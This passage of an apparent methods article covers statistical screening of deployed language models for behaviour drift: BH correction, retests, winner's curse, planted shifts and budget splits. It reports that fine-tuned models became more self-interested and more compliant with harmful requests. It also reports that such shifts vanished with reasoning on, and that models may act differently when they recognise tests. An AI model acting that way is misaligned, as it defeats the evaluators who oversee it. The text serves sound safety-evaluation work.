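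Public records support one of the eight reported changes: in January 2026, Together AI announced in its changelog that requests for one Mistral model would go to a different, larger model. Two other changes may be related to a similar announcement about a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no known explanation, so the share of the eight reports that are false could be anywhere from zero to seven-eighths.

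Changelogs rarely show whether a flagged shift is real. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine providers and found that eight keep a public changelog. At most four of them document behaviour changes for each version, and only two mark the changes that affect safety. None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety report.

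Even a confirmed change may have nothing to do with a trait. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third monitor, which compares short answers to a fixed set of prompts and accumulates the evidence with e-values. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it was not evidence that the model had become more flattering or more willing to help with crimes.

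These monitors are therefore most useful for triggering further tests. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year per endpoint, or $2,600 for 5,000 endpoints, and the screener could reserve the expensive trait measurements for endpoints where something has changed. Some endpoints are too unstable for this. In November 2025, nearly every check of one model at DeepInfra raised an alarm.

### Retesting a flag

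A flag from a trait screen needs a retest, and the screener should write down the procedure before the sweep. A reasonable version has four steps:

1. Measure the flagged model and its reference again, on the same day and the same servers, with prompts that were not in the sweep.
2. Have two AI judges from different model families score all the answers.
3. Test whether the increase exceeds the margin under each judge, keep the larger of the two p-values, and apply BH to all the retested flags together.
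4. Confirm the flags that pass. Drop a flag if the upper confidence limit of its increase is below the margin under both judges, and list the rest as unresolved.

The retest should use new answers, because a model may have been flagged only through chance variation in its sweep answers. In the running example, BH at 50% flags 450 models that shifted and 440 that did not. Suppose the screener retests one of the 440 unshifted models with 538 new prompts and a one-sided 5% test. The model is wrongly confirmed 5% of the time if the test uses only the new answers, but about 72% of the time if it pools the old and new answers. Guo and Romano (2017), in *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing*, warn that the second stage loses its error control unless it accounts for the first. They also show that both stages can use all the data with a suitable correction,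 but collecting new data is simpler for most screeners.

Collecting new answers to the old prompts is not enough either. The 440 unshifted models appear to have risen by about 5 points on average. If half of the variation behind this apparent rise comes from how individual models react to particular prompts, the same prompts would reproduce about half of it, however many answers the screener collects.

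The reference needs a retest because it may have moved. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, readings of one unmodified model varied between servers by up to about 3 points, as large as the margin in the running example. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved under an unchanged model name, while a related component stayed exactly the same. The model also went from reasoning before 59% of its answers in June to reasoning before all of them later.

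Taking the larger of two judges' p-values protects against bias in one of them. The larger p-value falls below a cutoff only if both do, so the test is valid as long as at least one judge is unbiased. Running the same judge twice doesn't give this protection. In the drift study, the same judge gave identical labels 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies again, so the second run would have repeated any bias.

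With 5,000 new prompts on each side and a 3-point margin, this procedure would confirm about 410 of the 450 real shifts if the judges agree. The remaining 40 or so would stay unresolved. It would drop nearly all of the 440 unshifted models and confirm practically none. As before, this is a best case, which assumes that no model has a small difference inside the margin.

A failed retest of a commercial service is harder to interpret because the provider may have withdrawn a faulty update in the meantime. The retest should therefore follow the flag within hours, and the record should give the dates of both measurements.

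### How much a holdout check removes

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured the benefit of a second look in the related problem of finding what kinds of questions a model gets wrong. They split the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half. For each property of a question, such as being long, they calculated the difference in error rates between questions with and without it. They shuffled the property's labels among the questions to make *decoys*, which show how large a difference chance can produce.

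A property advances to the holdout if its difference is above a threshold shared by all properties. The number of chance results above this threshold, estimated from the decoys, must be at most 10% of the number of real properties above it. On the holdout questions, the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

To count false findings, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that no property had any real connection with them. These are the results for 41 properties and 115 questions:

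| Decoys | Chance of any false finding, discovery half only | Chance after the holdout check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.6% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.8% | 3.7% |

A small number of decoys gives a poor estimate of rare chance results. If only one decoy in 200 would show a difference above some threshold, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 decoys does. The procedure then estimates zero false findings above that threshold, much as a permutation test can give a p-value of zero if 1 isn't added to the counts. BH with exact permutation p-values did better than the decoys on the same questions, with false findings in 4.6% of runs before the holdout check and 1.4% after it.

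The holdout check removed a little over 60% of the false alarms, which is modest for a method that uses half of the data. The test is weak because the holdout half is so small. With 60 questions, half of which have the property, a property with no real effect still passes the 10-point rule in the right direction about 22% of the time. A retest with thousands of prompts and a significance test removes far more false alarms.

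Deleting doubtful flags after an FDR correction can invalidate its guarantee, just as deleting duplicates can. The four-step retest avoids this problem by applying BH again to p-values from new data.

### Why flagged shifts look too large

The luck that helps a model get flagged also exaggerates its shift. In the running example, a real 5-point rise passes BH at 10% only if the observed rise is at least 7.3 points. The 125 real shifts on the list therefore have an average observed rise of 8.3 points, two-thirds more than the true 5 points. Statisticians call this exaggeration the *winner's curse*, after auctions where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

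For a true shift t, a standard error s and a cutoff c, the average observed shift among flagged models is

t + s × φ(a) / [1 − Φ(a)], with a = (c − t)/s,

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a. In the example, a is 1.15 and the second term is 3.3 points. With 2,150 prompts, almost every real shift passes the cutoff, so there is little selection and the average is 5.1 points.

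In a preliminary run on seven traits, the drift study found that harmful fine-tuning had made a model about 18 points worse on self-interest, meaning that it sought resources or influence beyond what its task required. Because the first run had singled out this trait, the study tested it again with new questions and found the model 12 points worse. The first estimate was also very uncertain, with an interval from 7 to 30 points. In the audit by Repantis and colleagues, one pattern shrank from 36 points on the discovery half to 5 on the holdout.

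Luck can also inflate the top scores in public rankings of AI models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 systems had scores. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the paper estimates that 0.9 points of this was luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

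Their correction draws a smaller set of m tasks at random from the N real ones, allowing repeats, and ranks the systems again. It then measures how much higher the new top system scores on the draw than on all N tasks. The average difference over thousands of draws, multiplied by √(m/N), estimates the inflation of the original top score. For SWE-bench Verified, m was 268.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the average error of the winning score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations with known true scores, it reduced the error from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The correction does not remove inflation from other sources, such as training on the test questions, and it can overcorrect when the systems' real differences are about as large as the noise.

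A screener could use this method to correct the largest shifts in a ranked list, but it estimates the inflation at a given rank, not for every model above a cutoff. The screener could also solve the formula above for t. For an observed rise of 8.3 points, this gives the correct answer, 5 points. But for an observed rise of 7.5 points, barely above the cutoff, it gives an absurd answer of about −13 points. Partial pooling is more stable if the prior is reasonable.

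The best estimate of a flagged shift's size comes from the retest alone. This estimate needs no correction if the screener reports it for every retested flag. If the screener reports only confirmed flags, a slight winner's curse returns, because retests that came out low by chance are left out.

### What to publish with a flag

A published flag should include the retest estimate and its confidence interval, not the larger estimate from the sweep. It should also include the reference, the margin, the dates and the number of hypotheses on the screening list. The same record should include the dropped and unresolved flags, so readers can see how often the sweep was wrong.

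The screener should also disclose how many versions of the analysis they tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many unreported attempts it would take to undermine a model's lead on a leaderboard. They tested 394 claims that one model was better than the one ranked just below it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. Only three passed an ordinary test, even before correcting for hidden attempts. One of those three loses its support if the developer privately tried three or more versions and submitted the best.

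A screener who tries three judges or three sets of prompts and reports the most striking result creates the same problem. The problem is smaller if the attempts give similar results, as closely related versions of a model often do, but readers can't judge this unless they know about the other attempts.

There may also be legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover benchmarking.

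### Planting known shifts

Retesting the flagged models shows which flags were false, but not which shifts the screen missed. To estimate how many it missed, the screener can add models with known shifts and count how many the screen detects.

The drift study planted shifts by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of harmful answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning switched off, scored 5 points worse on self-interest than a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice when a quarter of the training answers were harmful. The drop grew to 15 points at half, 30 at three-quarters and 43 when all the answers were harmful.

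The study also reports the smallest change that it could detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors for a single two-sided 5% test. This varied widely:

- about 3 points for self-interest in the Qwen model with reasoning on, which gave the good answer about 95% of the time
- about 6.5 to 11 points for the same trait in models that started at 63% to 85%
- 11 to 23 points for harmful requests, where the study had only 35 questions.

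A large screen needs a stricter cutoff. In the running example, BH's cutoff of 3.64 raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 4.5, so all of these figures grow by 60%. The limit would be about 5 points for the best-measured trait and 18 to 37 points for harmful requests.

Small audits can miss very large effects. Repantis and colleagues planted one pattern in simulated data with the same numbers of questions and properties as their 115-question audit. When the pattern raised the error rate by 15 points, the full procedure confirmed it 3.8% of the time. The rise had to be about 46 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. The real audit confirmed no patterns, which is weak evidence that the model had none.

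Mixing answers from two models is a cheaper way to plant shifts than fine-tuning a hundred models. Suppose a base model complies with 10% of harmful requests and an openly uncensored version complies with 80%. If the screener takes the uncensored model's answers on a random 7% of prompts and the base model's answers on the rest, the mixture complies with about 15%. Screening the mixture tests the prompts, the judge and the statistics together, though a real 5-point shift might be subtler and harder for the judge to recognise. About 100 planted shifts of one size are enough to estimate the screen's power at that size to within 10 percentage points.

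For commercial services, documented updates can play the same role. Abraham and Bucknall report that the model name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. A monitor that had run throughout could be scored on how many it detected. Leshin and colleagues deliberately made changes on their own server. Their monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower-precision weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

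The planted models should stay off the screening list, as should openly uncensored ones. The screener can run BH on the real models first, then count how many planted ones would pass the resulting cutoff.

The results should appear by size of shift, because a single figure for power hides the differences. For the running example, with 538 prompts in the sweep, the expected results are:

| Rate rises from 10% to | Flagged by BH at 10% | Flagged by BH at 50%, then confirmed with 5,000 prompts |
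|---|---|---|
| 12% (within the margin) | 0.5% | almost never |
| 15% | 13% | 41% |
| 20% | 84% | 98% |
| 25% | over 99% | over 99% |

Dividing the number of confirmed shifts by the power gives an estimate of the total number of shifts. If all shifts are 5 points, the power is 41%, and the screen confirms 410, then there are about 1,000 shifts and the screen missed about 590. In practice the sizes vary, and this method can't estimate how many shifts there are of sizes that the screen almost never detects.

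Retesting some of the unflagged models gives an estimate of how many shifts were missed that does not depend on planted shifts. After BH at 50%, about 550 real shifts remain among 99,110 unflagged hypotheses. Four-fifths of these shifts have p-values between 0.0044 and 0.1, a range that contains only about 9,900 hypotheses. Retesting a random 1,000 of those hypotheses with 5,000 prompts each would take 5 million answers and confirm about 40 shifts. The screener could then estimate that the screen missed between 300 and 600 shifts in that range.

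### A cheap first pass and a costly second one

Once the screener knows the power for each size of shift, they can decide how to divide the budget between the sweep and the retest. Drug researchers face the same decision when they test large collections of chemicals. *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control* (Feng, Basu and colleagues, 2017) simulated a search through 500 compounds with a budget of $250,000. The first test cost $20 per measurement, while the second cost $50 and its results had a third of the variance.

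The two-stage method simulates many combinations of the number of first-stage measurements per compound and the number of compounds that go on to the second stage. It picks the combination expected to yield the most confirmed hits while controlling the FDR in the second stage. It sets no limit on false positives in the first stage, which only serves to reduce the number of compounds that need the more expensive test.

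The same approach works well for the running example. Each design below uses about 58 million answers from the tested models:

| Design | First-pass prompts | Hypotheses retested | Prompts per retest | Real shifts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, BH at 10% | 583 | none | none | about 165 |
| BH at 50%, then retest | 538 | 890 | 5,000 | about 410 |
| Retest every p-value below 0.02 | 400 | 2,500 | 7,300 | about 510 |

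The one-pass design does not include the 3-point margin, and a tenth of its flags are false. Both two-pass designs include the margin in the retest and confirm almost no unshifted models. Moving a quarter of the sweep's budget to the retest finds another 100 real shifts, because a shorter sweep still excludes most unshifted models.

If the first pass uses only 269 prompts, it lets through so many unshifted models that the number of confirmed shifts falls again, to about 435 at best, with a first-pass cutoff of 0.05. The best split depends on how large and how common the shifts are, so screeners should repeat the calculation with results from their own planted models.

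It makes sense to use a looser first-pass cutoff for the most dangerous traits than for the others. A false flag leads only to a retest, but a shift missed in the first pass won't be tested again until the next sweep.

### Shifts that do not appear in the test

Planted shifts can also reveal a failure that more prompts would not fix. In the drift study, the Qwen model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice scored 30 points worse on self-interest than its control with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, well within the noise. A second judge, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also found almost no difference with reasoning on.

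In a separate run, letting the model reason for just 256 tokens hid most of the shift, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. The study found no sign that the model was reasoning its way to a selfish answer and then concealing it, since the reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and mainly changed how the model answers directly.

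A screener who tests only with reasoning on would pass this model, but a user who turned reasoning off to save money would get the changed behaviour. Reasoning models therefore need tests in both settings, which doubles the number of hypotheses. The model's internal activations revealed the change, but only a screener who has the weights can examine them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated the study's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like test questions. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, but the model might still have behaved differently with real users.

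A screener uses corrections for multiple comparisons to decide which observed differences to believe. If a shifted model behaves like its reference on every prompt and in every setting the screener tries, no cutoff will reveal the shift.
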